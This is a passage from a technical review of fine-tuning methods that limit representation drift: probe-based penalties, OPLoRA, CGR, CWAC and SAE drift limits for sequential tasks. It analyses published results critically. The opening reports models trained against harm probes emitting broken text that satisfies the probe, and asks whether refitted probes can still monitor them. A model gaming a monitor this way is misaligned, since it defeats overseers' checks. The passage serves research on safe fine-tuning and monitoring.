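The harm scores also don't show that the trained models became less coherent. The models almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a readable recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. But many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text, such as a numbered list with nothing after the numbers. The probe loss rewards activations that don't look harmful, so gibberish can satisfy it as well as a sensible refusal.

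Training against dishonesty had no such side effect. Using one updated linear probe raised Qwen3-14B's share of honest answers under pressure from 47% to 63%, and using a set of them raised it to 75%. The answers stayed coherent, and the model often corrected a false premise in the request.

After this training, new linear probes could still distinguish harmful from benign text about as well as before. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random harmful example above a random benign one, was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally. The trained models could therefore still be monitored with a newly fitted probe.

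A trainer could adapt refitting to an ordinary drift penalty, but refitting after every step requires running up to 1,500 labelled answers through the model each time. The probe runs lasted at most 50 steps. In a longer fine-tuning run, the trainer would probably have to refit less often, which would give the activations more time to move away from the current probe. The target score would still have to come from the original probe on the original model, so the trainer would need to keep the original and refitted probes on the same scale.

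The improvement in safety was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations raised the harm score of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct only from 0.11 to 0.12. One untested explanation is that the probe training made only a small change to a model that was otherwise still harmful, and further fine-tuning overrode it.

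## Anchoring general concepts while confining the weight update

The penalties described so far act on activations or predictions and mostly leave the adapter's weights unrestricted. Other methods restrict the weight update. Kowsar and colleagues combine the two approaches in Concept-Guided Retention (CGR), which discourages weight changes that point away from the task and keeps a set of general concepts fixed.

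### Keeping the update away from important directions

A typical weight restriction is the one that Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, add to LoRA. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each term turns input along $v_i$ into output along $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. Xiong and Xie assume that the terms with the largest $\sigma_i$ hold most of the model's essential knowledge. They collect the $k$ leading output directions in $U_k$ and the matching input directions in $V_k$, and restrict the update to

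$$\Delta W = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,BA\,(I - V_kV_k^\top)$$

The right factor removes the protected directions from the adapter's input, and the left factor removes them from its output. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the $k$ leading terms unchanged, except for a small error from approximating the decomposition.

This guarantee is limited because activations from ordinary text usually lie partly outside the protected input directions, and the adapter can respond to that part. The layer's output on unrelated text can therefore still change by any amount along unprotected directions.

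The gains in retention were mostly small. After training Llama-2-7B on 100,000 maths problems, OPLoRA with $k = 128$ scored 67.3% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 62.2% for LoRA. It was less than a point better on two other retention tests. It also scored higher on school maths problems, with 49.4% compared with 44.9%. After training on common-sense questions, its advantage in retention was between 0.2 and 0.8 points on each test. Xiong and Xie don't report the original model's scores, so we can't tell how much either method forgot. In the common-sense run, the projections increased training time by 19%.

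Two related adapters use data to choose their directions. LoRA-Null starts the adapter in directions that a sample of text hardly uses, so at first the adapter has no effect on that text. CorDA decomposes the weights after accounting for the inputs they usually receive. Kowsar and colleagues tested CGR on top of all three.

### Choosing what to change and what to keep

CGR uses an existing SAE at layer 8 of CLIP's image encoder or layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Before fine-tuning, CGR runs the original model on the task data and selects two sets of features that don't overlap.

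The task concepts are those with the greatest estimated effect on the task loss. For feature $j$, with score $z_{t,j}$ at token $t$, the estimate is

$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t z_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\partial z_{t,j}}\right]\right|$$

Multiplying a score by its gradient approximates how much the loss would change if the feature were switched off. CGR keeps the top 128 features in CLIP and the top 256 in Llama.

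The retained concepts are the 128 features with the highest average score on the task data, excluding the task concepts. In a set of aircraft photographs, for example, propellers might be a task concept and sky a retained one. Kowsar and colleagues expect these frequently active features to be most at risk, because the update responds to the same inputs that activate them.

The training objective adds a penalty for each set:

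$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{conf}}\lVert (I - UU^\top)\Delta W\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{anc}}\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f(h_\theta(x)) - f(h_{\theta_0}(x))\rVert^2$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the task concepts' directions. The first penalty, the confine term, is the sum of the squared entries of the part of $\Delta W$ that writes outside that span. It is a soft projection, because the adapter can still write outside the span if that helps the task enough. The second penalty, the anchor term, is a two-sided drift penalty on the retained concepts' scores $f$, with negative scores set to zero.

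The anchor measures drift on the task's own inputs rather than on neutral ones, so a giraffe feature gets no direct protection if giraffes never appear in the aircraft photographs. As with BLOCK-EM, the anchor also can't constrain adapters in layers after the SAE's layer.

### How a confined update can move a retained concept

An update that writes only along task directions may still move other concepts, because SAE features aren't perpendicular to one another. A two-dimensional example, based on the construction in Kowsar and colleagues' proof, shows how this happens.

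In this example, the only task direction is $(1, 0)$. A retained concept's score on an activation $(h_1, h_2)$ is $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$, so the cosine between the concept's direction and the task direction is 0.6. On one input, the original activation is $(1, 1)$, which gives the concept a score of 1.4. The vector entering the adapted layer is assumed to have length 1, and the update is assumed to respond only to that vector.

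| Added to the activation | Concept score | Squared drift | Confine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2.6 | 1.44 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 3.8 | 5.76 | 0 |
| (2, −1.5) | 1.4 | 0 | 2.25 |

The second and third updates fully satisfy the confine term, yet they move the concept, and doubling the update quadruples the squared drift. The last update keeps the concept still, but only by leaving the task subspace. The two penalties therefore conflict in this example. With more task directions, the adapter may be able to combine them in a way that helps the task without moving the retained concepts.

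Kowsar and colleagues' proposition bounds the drift in general. Let $w_j$ be the vector that reads retained concept $j$, $x$ the input to the adapted layer, and $\Delta f$ the change in the retained scores. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}_A(x)\sum_{j \in J}(w_j \cdot \Delta W x)^2\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\lVert\Delta f(x)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{j}(w_j \cdot \Delta W x)^2\right]$$

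Here $J$ is a group of retained concepts, and $A$ is a set of inputs on which all of them are active both before and after the update. The factor $\mathbf{1}_A(x)$ is 1 for those inputs and 0 for the rest. While a concept stays active, its score changes by exactly $w_j \cdot \Delta W x$, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound also counts changes in a concept's raw value that don't affect its score. If the raw value rises from −2 to −0.8, the score is zero both times, but the upper bound still adds $1.2^2 = 1.44$. In the numerical example the two bounds are equal.

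The proposition assumes that only one layer is adapted, the last one before the SAE. In the experiments, adapters in earlier layers also change the input, from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The layer's output then changes by

$$\Delta W x + W_0\delta + \Delta W\delta$$

and the bounds cover only the first term. The second passes through the frozen weights and can move a retained concept even if $\Delta W$ is zero. The researchers therefore offer the proposition as a way to understand why weight restrictions fall short, not as a guarantee about the trained models.

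In CLIP, the retained concepts' drift rose to about 0.06 to 0.09 during training with methods that restrict only weights, but stayed near 0.01 with CGR. The confine term alone reduced the update's component along the retained concepts' directions, but it didn't control the drift in those concepts' scores.

### Results in CLIP and Llama

The CLIP experiments covered ten image tasks. Retention is accuracy on four other datasets of everyday objects and scenes, where CLIP matches each image to a text label without further training. This measures the model's own predictions rather than those of trained probes, which Mukhoti and colleagues used.

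For the language experiments, Kowsar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on instructions and tested its knowledge with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A judge model rated its instruction-following from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench. The table gives each result first without CGR, then with it. AdaptFormer is a small nonlinear network that runs alongside part of each layer, and SAILS is a LoRA variant that starts from SAE directions.

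| Adapter | CLIP retention | TriviaQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.6 | 61.5 | – |
| LoRA | 74.1 → 80.2 | 27.6 → 43.5 | 5.8 → 6.2 |
| OPLoRA | 74.4 → 80.8 | 40.2 → 51.1 | 5.7 → 5.6 |
| LoRA-Null | 79.6 → 81.7 | 47.0 → 55.9 | 3.5 → 3.3 |
| CorDA | 76.6 → 79.8 | 40.5 → 45.7 | 5.3 → 5.3 |
| AdaptFormer | 78.6 → 81.4 | 38.1 → 59.4 | 5.0 → 4.4 |
| SAILS | 72.7 → 79.8 | 32.0 → 42.9 | 5.8 → 5.7 |

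CGR improved CLIP's retention in all 60 combinations of task and adapter. With plain LoRA, it prevented 72% of the forgetting, and average accuracy on the ten tasks rose from 76.3% to 77.1%. OPLoRA alone was hardly better than LoRA at preserving CLIP's abilities, though it helped a lot on TriviaQA.

Accuracy fell on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On house numbers (SVHN), it fell from 89.4% to 85.8% with LoRA and by 2.7 to 4.1 points with each of the other adapters. Kowsar and colleagues also mention a loss on a task on the orientation of synthetic shapes. They don't mention the drop on satellite images, which was 1.1 to 2.3 points with four of the six adapters.

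The likely reason is that reading digits requires larger changes to CLIP's general features than recognizing aircraft does, so holding those features in place obstructs the learning. The SAE is a less likely cause. It was trained on natural images and represents synthetic shapes badly, but it reconstructed house numbers about as well as aircraft, and CGR didn't reduce LoRA's accuracy on aircraft.

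With LoRA on Llama, CGR prevented nearly half of the drop in TriviaQA score and didn't lower the MT-Bench score. But almost all the measured benefit was on TriviaQA. On two other sets of factual questions, ordinary LoRA scored higher than the original model, so there was no forgetting to prevent. Some of the apparent loss on TriviaQA may therefore come from a change in how the model phrases its answers rather than in what it knows.

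AdaptFormer with CGR came closest to the original TriviaQA score, but its instruction-following score fell from 5.0 to 4.4. LoRA-Null had the best TriviaQA score without CGR and by far the worst MT-Bench score, which suggests that it retained more knowledge partly because it learned less. The MT-Bench scores come from single runs, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 means little. Kowsar and colleagues don't report the original model's MT-Bench score, which would show how much each adapter learned.

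### Which parts of CGR matter

To separate the contributions, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP with LoRA on aircraft and on bird species, then measured retention on CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday objects. Before fine-tuning, CLIP scored 78.2% on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Aircraft accuracy | Retention | Bird accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 59.3 | 53.1 | 74.6 | 59.5 |
| Confine term only | 59.8 | 66.3 | 75.6 | 66.9 |
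| Anchor term only | 59.2 | 66.2 | 75.6 | 70.6 |
| Both (CGR) | 60.1 | 72.0 | 76.4 | 73.2 |
| OPLoRA with anchor | 59.1 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 70.2 |
| Hard projection only | 57.5 | 43.8 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| Hard projection with anchor | 58.4 | 63.8 | 75.2 | 69.4 |

Each term helps on its own, and using both helps more. The hard projection forces the update to write only along the task concepts' directions. Surprisingly, it left retention on the aircraft task 9 points lower than LoRA did, whereas the soft penalty raised it by 13 points.

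The direction of the update can't fully explain this difference. At the strongest setting of the confine term, almost none of the update lay outside the task subspace, yet CGR retained 70.9% after training on aircraft, compared with 63.8% for the hard projection with the same anchor.

A possible explanation is that the soft penalty also shrinks the whole update. For LoRA the penalty is $\lVert (I - UU^\top)BA\rVert_F^2$, which training can reduce by shrinking $A$, and this also weakens the update inside the task subspace. A hard projection removes the part outside the subspace and doesn't limit the rest. Consistent with this explanation, CGR reduced the size of LoRA-Null's update on aircraft from 37 to 22. A run with a simple penalty on update size would test the explanation, but the paper doesn't include one.

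Retention also depended on the number of task concepts. Using 32 instead of 128 raised it to 75.3% for aircraft and 75.7% for birds without lowering task accuracy. With 512, retention was 8.1 points lower than with 32 for aircraft and 5.0 points lower for birds. A rank-8 update needs few directions, so a small task set doesn't obstruct it, while a large one permits more unnecessary changes and removes frequently active features from the retained set.

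### Does it matter which concepts the anchor holds?

The researchers then varied the anchored set. The last column gives the set's share of total SAE activation on the task images.

| Anchored | Retention, aircraft | Retention, birds | Share of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 most active | 72.0 | 73.2 | 53% |
| 128 at random | 69.2 | 70.6 | 4% |
| 128 least active | 64.8 | 67.9 | under 0.1% |
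| All except task concepts | 66.4 | 68.6 | 98% |
| All active, weighted by activation | 73.0 | 74.1 | – |
| Whole activation (LDIFS) | 64.8 | 67.2 | – |

Anchoring the least active features should do almost nothing, but retention in that row is well above LoRA's 53.1%. The runs in this table therefore seem to include the confine term, which gives 66.3% retention by itself. Against that baseline, anchoring every concept outside the task set added nothing on aircraft and less than two points on birds.

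In CLIP, anchoring the most active concepts beat anchoring random ones by about 2.7 points, more than the variation between training runs. But the weighted anchor did at least as well while covering all of the roughly 4,000 active concepts and penalizing most strongly those with the highest average activation. So a broad penalty isn't harmful in itself. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the unweighted version's poor result to dilution, since it spreads the penalty evenly over many features that hardly matter.

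A larger coefficient might have compensated for the dilution. The researchers compared the weighted and selected anchors at the same strength and don't report tuning the strength of the unweighted one. The LDIFS comparison has a similar weakness, since LDIFS's squared distance over whole activations needs its own coefficient, while CGR's coefficient came from a sweep.

Choosing the concepts from CIFAR-100 gave slightly lower retention (69.5%) than choosing them from the task images (71.5%), even though CIFAR-100 was also the retention test. This may be because the anchor still measured drift on images of aircraft or birds, where many CIFAR-100 concepts are probably inactive and add nothing to the penalty. The experiment therefore tests outside data only for selecting concepts. Measuring drift on unrelated images as well would better test neutral inputs.

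Selecting which concepts to anchor made hardly any difference in the language experiments. TriviaQA scores were 43.5% with 128 selected concepts, 43.4% with 128 random ones, and 42.1% with a penalty on every active feature, as in SAE-FD. These results are indistinguishable, since CGR's TriviaQA score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across three runs. Averages over the three knowledge tests were also very close, at 22.6% for selected concepts and 22.1% for random ones.

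None of the language runs used the confine term alone, so that term may have produced most of the effect, with the anchor adding little. Either way, the Llama results provide no evidence that selecting concepts carefully is worth the effort.

### What the correlations with drift can show

Across their runs, Kowsar and colleagues found that models whose retained concepts drifted more kept less accuracy on everyday images. The correlation was −0.63 after training on aircraft, −0.70 on birds and −0.87 on textures.

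These correlations combine runs with the anchor, which have low drift and high retention, and runs without it, which mostly have high drift and low retention. Any method that improved retention and also reduced drift would produce the same pattern, even if the lower drift didn't cause the improvement. This is plausible because the confine term improved retention considerably without controlling the retained concepts' drift. Correlations within each group of runs would be more informative.

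Deleting all 128 retained concepts from trained models reduced accuracy on everyday images by about 10 points, while deleting 128 random active features had no effect. This shows that the models use the selected concepts. It is weaker evidence that those concepts are special, because they carry far more of the activation than 128 random features do.

Deletion is also much more drastic than drift. Multiplying the concepts' contribution in the original CLIP model by 1.5 lowered average accuracy on two object datasets only from 86.0% to 85.0%. Fine-tuning changes different concepts by different amounts, which may do more damage than this uniform increase, but the steering experiment doesn't test that.

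### Protecting refusals with both constraints

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC) to prevent this. Its experiments used full fine-tuning, not LoRA, so the results apply to adapters only by analogy.

The activation constraint is a drift penalty on 100 SAE features linked to safety. CWAC trains the SAE mostly on harmful prompts that the original model refuses. During fine-tuning, each batch of task data comes with a batch of harmful prompts, and the penalty is the squared change in the 100 feature scores on those prompts. Unlike CGR, CWAC therefore measures drift directly on the inputs where the model should stay the same.

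The weight constraint applies to the matrices that write the output of each MLP block in the middle layers. It works as follows:

1. Run the original model on harmful prompts and collect the inputs to each matrix as the columns of $X$.
2. Find the directions along which these inputs have almost no variation, and build a projection $\Pi$ onto them, so that $\Pi X \approx 0$.
3. During fine-tuning, multiply every gradient for that matrix by $\Pi$ on the right.

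The resulting update satisfies $\Delta W X \approx 0$, so it has almost no effect on the original inputs from harmful prompts. This is close to the solution in the earlier toy calculation, where the adapter responds only to the part of the task input that the protected input lacks. CWAC's projection controls which inputs the update responds to, so it is a more direct way to leave certain inputs unaffected than CGR's confine term, which controls where the update writes.

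Confining the weight update gives only partial protection, because other weights in the model are free to change and alter the inputs that reach the protected matrix. Peng and colleagues therefore argue that neither confining the update nor anchoring general concepts is sufficient alone. They overstate the case when they claim that activations could shift a lot even if the weights barely changed. On a fixed prompt, fine-tuning can move activations only by changing weights somewhere, so their argument applies only to methods that leave some weights or directions free.

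The projection may also be less exact in practice than in the derivation. The researchers trained with AdamW, which rescales each gradient entry separately, and this can push a projected gradient back outside the permitted directions.

They fine-tuned four chat models on sentiment, news topics and school maths, with 5,000 harmless examples per task, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to unseen harmful prompts. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

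| Model | Unsafe answers, no defence | Unsafe answers, CWAC | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.45% | 10.81% | 85.04% | 85.12% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.03% | 9.77% | 87.16% | 87.78% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.45% | 24.22% | 85.75% | 85.61% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.23% | 10.05% | 90.74% | 91.59% |

CWAC greatly reduced unsafe answers with almost no average loss in task performance. The largest losses on single tasks were 3.3 points for Mistral on maths and 2.3 points for Llama-2 on news topics. It also helped when part of the training data was harmful. With Llama-2 on the sentiment task, 5% harmful data led to 72.7% unsafe answers without a defence and 10.5% with CWAC. At 50% harmful data, the rates were 82.0% and 30.8%.

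The comparison with data mixing is less convincing, because Peng and colleagues may have used a poor version of this defence. Adding a small set of safety examples left 19% to 34% of answers unsafe and lowered average task accuracy by 18 to 21 points. Such a large loss from a small addition is unexpected, since mixing in 5% ordinary data barely affected learning in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments.

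The results for each constraint alone are also more mixed than the theory suggests. The averages here are calculated from the results on the three tasks, because two of the published averages don't match those results.

| Unsafe answers | No defence | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
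| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The weight projection alone prevented most of the harm in every model and always did better than the activation penalty alone. Adding the penalty to the projection helped in three models but worsened the results for Mistral. For Llama-2, the combined method's advantage is under two points, which may be noise. Undefended Llama-3 gave 66.0% unsafe answers in the main experiments and 52.2% in these experiments, so results for the same setup can evidently differ by a lot.

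In every model, using both constraints gave average task accuracy 4 to 5 points higher than using the projection alone. This is also odd, because a second restriction would normally make a task harder to learn, and Peng and colleagues don't explain why it helped.

CWAC was also sensitive to the learning rate. As the rate was raised to $10^{-4}$, the share of unsafe answers rose from 35% to 68% with CWAC and from 53% to 80% without a defence. LoRA often uses rates at least that high (Xiong and Xie used $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$), though the same rate affects an adapter differently from the full weights.

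Training the SAE took about 6.5 hours on one GPU and computing the projections took 18 minutes, but a provider can reuse the SAE and the projections for later fine-tuning runs on the same model. Each fine-tuning epoch then took 44 to 46 minutes instead of 42. The harmful prompts are probably short, which would explain why processing them added so little time.

LoRA could make the weight constraint more reliable. If the model used $BA\Pi$ as the update in every forward pass, much as OPLoRA builds its projections into the adapter, the update would stay within the permitted directions whatever the optimiser did. A trainer could then add the penalty on safety features and check whether the combination still improves on the projection alone. Peng and colleagues didn't test this version.

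## Drift limits for a sequence of tasks

CGR and CWAC protect what a model could do before fine-tuning. A model that learns several tasks in turn also has to keep what it learned from the earlier ones, so staying close to the original model isn't enough. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) train one LoRA adapter on eight or ten tasks in a row and limit how far SAE features can drift during each task.

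The main model is Gemma-2 9B-it, with rank-256 adapters and SAEs of 16,384 features at three layers. The main benchmark, TRACE, has eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each. The tasks include judging the stance of Chinese texts, summarising meetings, completing Python code, arithmetic, and simplifying German news.

### A ceiling and a floor on drift

Before each task, the method scores how much the task uses each feature. It runs the original model on the task's data, averages each feature's activation, and scales the averages so that the largest is 1. It then adds to each feature's score a share of the scores of the ten features with the most similar directions, since these may represent related concepts, and caps the result at 1. The final score $m_i$ is close to 1 for features central to the task and close to 0 for most others.

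Let $d_i$ be the mean drift of feature $i$, the absolute change in its value averaged over tokens. Training minimises the task loss subject to

$$d_i \le \varepsilon_s \ \text{ for preserved features}, \qquad d_i \ge \varepsilon_p m_i \ \text{ for all features}$$

The ceiling $\varepsilon_s$ is a standard drift limit. The floor $\varepsilon_p m_i$ instead requires the features that the task uses to move by a minimum amount, which rules out the solution in which the model avoids drift by learning nothing.

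A standard way to enforce the ceiling is to add $\mu(d_i - \varepsilon_s)$ to the loss, where the multiplier $\mu$ is the price of exceeding it. With a fixed price, training would keep pushing the drift towards zero even below the ceiling. Ning and colleagues therefore let the price depend on the size of the violation. They subtract a cost $a\mu^2$ and take the $\mu$ that makes the expression largest:

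$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\left[\mu(d_i - \varepsilon_s) - a\mu^2\right] = \frac{1}{4a}\max(0,\, d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2$$

Below the ceiling, the best $\mu$ is zero and the term disappears. The same step for the floor gives the full loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{F}\sum_{i} p_i \max(0,\, d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{F}\sum_{i} \max(0,\, \varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2$$

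Here $F$ is the number of features, $p_i$ says how strongly to preserve feature $i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Both penalties are squared hinges. The first is the penalty with an allowance described earlier, applied to average drift, and the second is its mirror image. In the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ceiling was 0.15 and the floor 0.032, which would give penalties like these:

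| Feature | Mean drift | Limit | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task ($p = 1$, $m = 0$) | 0.10 | at most 0.15 | 0 |
| Unrelated to the task | 0.25 | at most 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Central to the task ($p = 0$, $m = 1$) | 0.05 | at least 0.032 | 0 |
| Central to the task | 0.012 | at least 0.032 | 0.0004 |

The ceiling is fairly loose. It is the 90th percentile of the drift measured when training on the first task without protection, so about nine in ten of the features to be preserved would have stayed below it anyway.

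A ceiling on average drift could also let a feature for a rare concept change a lot without any penalty, because an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens. If a feature is active on one token in a hundred and its value changes by 10 on each of those tokens, its average drift is only 0.10.

### Current text or stored text

The method has two variants. The data-free variant keeps no text from earlier tasks. It measures drift from the original model on the current task's text and sets $p_i = 1 - m_i$, so it preserves features the current task doesn't use. It cannot identify which features the earlier tasks used.

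Using the original model as the reference could itself cause forgetting. Suppose the third task moved a feature that the eighth task doesn't use. During the eighth task, the penalty pulls that feature back towards its original value, which may undo some of what the model learned in the third task. The ceiling leaves some room for earlier changes, but perhaps not enough. In Gemma, the researchers set the ceiling penalty's weight so that the penalty would be 5% of the task loss at the drift seen on the first task, but during the last task it was typically 3.6 times as large as the task loss.

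The replay variant stores the activations of 200 training sequences at the end of each task. At every later training step, it draws four stored sequences and runs the current model on them. It then compares pre-activations, which are feature values before the SAE sets the small ones to zero. If $z_i$ is the current pre-activation, $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ the stored one and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the stored values, the penalty is

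$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{|z_i - z_i^{\text{ref}}|}{\sigma_i} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

A change of 0.8 standard deviations adds nothing to the penalty, and a change of 1.5 adds 0.25. The limit applies separately at every token, so averaging can't hide a large change on a rare token. The reference is the model as it was right after the earlier task, so the penalty also protects what the model learned from that task.

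The replay variant covers all 16,384 features, not just selected concepts. Each feature's pre-activation is a linear read-out of the activation plus a constant. The activation has only 3,584 dimensions, so penalizing changes in all these read-outs restricts its movement in practically every direction. The penalty is therefore close to a penalty on drift in the whole activation with some tolerance, like *GeRe*'s threshold penalty on general texts.

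### Results on three task sequences

Ning and colleagues report three main measures. Overall performance is the average score on all tasks at the end of the sequence. Plasticity is the score on each task just after the model has learned it, averaged over tasks. Retention is the share of each task's initial score that remains at the end, also averaged over tasks.

The comparisons include EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, and SAE-FD, which matches stored SAE features. O-LoRA trains a new rank-32 adapter for each task and keeps it orthogonal to the earlier ones. Example replay mixes a share of each earlier task's data into later training. The table gives averages over three runs with Gemma on TRACE, and standard deviations for overall performance.

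| Method | Overall performance | Retention | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 ± 0.032 | 0.693 | 0.564 |
| EWC | 0.524 ± 0.016 | 0.896 | 0.584 |
| Data-free variant | 0.539 ± 0.015 | 0.932 | 0.580 |
| Example replay, 10% | 0.542 ± 0.014 | 0.932 | 0.576 |
| Replay variant | 0.559 ± 0.009 | 0.970 | 0.570 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 ± 0.025 | 0.956 | 0.591 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 ± 0.008 | 0.965 | 0.648 |

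Without protection, the model lost almost a third of what it had learned, and every method in the table prevented most of that loss. The data-free variant's lead over EWC and SAE-FD's lead over the replay variant are both within the variation between runs.

O-LoRA's lead is much larger than the variation between runs. It comes mostly from plasticity, which was higher than with no protection, so O-LoRA's small separate adapters may have learned these tasks better than the shared rank-256 adapter did. An unprotected run with a rank-32 adapter would help separate this from the effect of protection.

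Ning and colleagues rank the data-free variant first among methods that store no earlier data and add no parameters for each task. O-LoRA also stores no earlier data, but it does add parameters for each task, in adapters that a developer can merge into the model's weights afterwards. A developer who has room to store the adapters until then has little reason to exclude O-LoRA.

The researchers also trained Gemma on MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TRACE.

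| Method | MedCL: overall | MedCL: retention | Llama: overall | Llama: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.482 ± 0.010 | 0.745 | 0.556 ± 0.015 | 0.918 |
| EWC | 0.477 ± 0.021 | 0.747 | 0.564 ± 0.002 | 0.973 |
| Data-free variant | 0.501 ± 0.023 | 0.805 | 0.575 ± 0.006 | 0.930 |
| Replay variant | 0.620 ± 0.009 | 0.926 | 0.601 ± 0.004 | 0.979 |
| SAE-FD | 0.519 ± 0.015 | 0.832 | 0.597 ± 0.008 | 0.981 |
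| O-LoRA | 0.509 ± 0.011 | 0.863 | 0.602 ± 0.005 | 0.956 |

The replay variant did far better than the other methods on MedCL, but about 85% of its lead over SAE-FD comes from two of the ten tasks. On one of them, checking public health claims, it scored 0.862 and SAE-FD scored 0.231. On Llama there was little forgetting to prevent, and the replay variant, SAE-FD and O-LoRA scored about the same.

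In all three settings, the replay variant retained more than the data-free variant. This favours measuring drift on stored text, though the variants also differ in their reference model, tolerance and number of layers. On meeting summaries, the data-free variant finished well below EWC in both models (0.523 compared with 0.662 in Gemma), and in Llama it also finished below the unprotected model. This may be because its reference pulls it towards the original model.

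On TRACE with Gemma, the replay variant also beat example replay, even though it had access to only 4% of the earlier data and example replay had 10%. Penalizing drift on stored text therefore seems to work slightly better than training on it again.

Some of the measured forgetting is temporary. In one unprotected run, the score on meeting summaries fell from 0.658 to zero after two arithmetic tasks. It recovered to 0.482 after the model learned to simplify German news, without any further training on meetings. The arithmetic tasks had probably taught the model to give very short answers without destroying its ability to summarise. Even with the replay variant, the score fell from 0.662 to 0.439 before recovering to 0.630. TRACE always uses the same task order, and the final scores could look much worse if an arithmetic task came last.

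### How much the floor matters

Ning and colleagues tested the loss terms by switching the ceiling and the floor on and off in the data-free setup. The results are overall scores from single runs on TRACE with Gemma, with the floor at half the weight used in the main results.

| | With the floor | Without the floor |
|---|---|---|
| With the ceiling | 0.538 | 0.480 |
| Without the ceiling | 0.385 | 0.351 |

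Most of the benefit comes from the ceiling, and the floor contributes little without it. Adding the floor to the ceiling improved retention from 0.845 to 0.908 and plasticity from 0.577 to 0.592. Surprisingly, requiring more movement reduced forgetting. The researchers suggest that the floor directs the update towards the features of the current task. This is plausible, but the floor rewards any movement of those features, useful or not.

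The ceiling alone also scored lower than EWC, which averaged 0.524 over three runs. The data-free variant's small advantage over EWC therefore seems to depend on the floor, which EWC lacks. This weakens the argument that protecting features is inherently better than protecting weights. Adding a floor to EWC would make the comparison fairer.

Tightening the ceiling from the 90th to the 80th percentile of first-task drift lowered overall performance to 0.420, and a second run gave the same result. Doubling or halving the other settings mostly changed the score by less than 0.03, which is hard to distinguish from chance in single runs.

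### Time, memory and storage

The researchers measured the cost of each method with Gemma on one GPU.

| Method | Seconds per step | GPU memory | Stored per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.70 | 30.0 GB | – |
| Data-free variant | 1.88 | 31.7 GB | 197 KB |
| Replay variant | 2.26 | 33.8 GB | 1.4 GB |
| EWC | 1.80 | 37.3 GB | 6.5 GB |
| O-LoRA (at half its usual rank) | 1.78 | 21.4 GB | 0.45 GB |
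| SAE-FD | 6.54 | 35.2 GB | 1.4 GB |

The 197 kilobytes hold the scores $m_i$ for three layers. Training uses a task's scores only during that task, so a trainer can discard them afterward. The figure excludes the SAEs, which take up about 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per number and are shared by all tasks.

The table also excludes the resources needed to obtain a good SAE. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the public SAEs reconstructed only about 57% of the variance in the activations, so the researchers trained their own, which reconstructed about 90%.

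EWC stores a reference value and an importance score for every trainable parameter. This data takes up 6.5 gigabytes because the adapter is very large, with 864 million parameters. At rank 16, EWC would need about 0.4 gigabytes. With the large adapter, moving the data off the GPU frees about 7 gigabytes of memory but makes each step take three times as long.

The replay variant's storage grows with every task and reaches about 11 gigabytes after eight tasks. Example replay stores only text, which takes a few megabytes, so it may be the better choice where storage matters more than a few points of retention.

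### Matching stored features exactly

SAE-FD also uses 200 stored examples per task but has no tolerance for small changes. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, train an SAE with 32,768 features on outputs from the model's last layer. After each task, they store these outputs for the 200 examples. During later tasks, they encode the stored and current outputs with the frozen SAE and penalise the difference:

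$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FD}} = 1 - \cos(f, f^{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{A}} (f_k - f_k^{\text{ref}})^2$$

Here $f$ and $f^{\text{ref}}$ are the current and stored pre-activations, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of features that were active in the stored version. The cosine term keeps the overall pattern of features similar, and the squared term preserves the strength of the active ones. Because the cosine term covers every feature, Zhang and colleagues' claim that inactive features are free to change is true only of the squared term.

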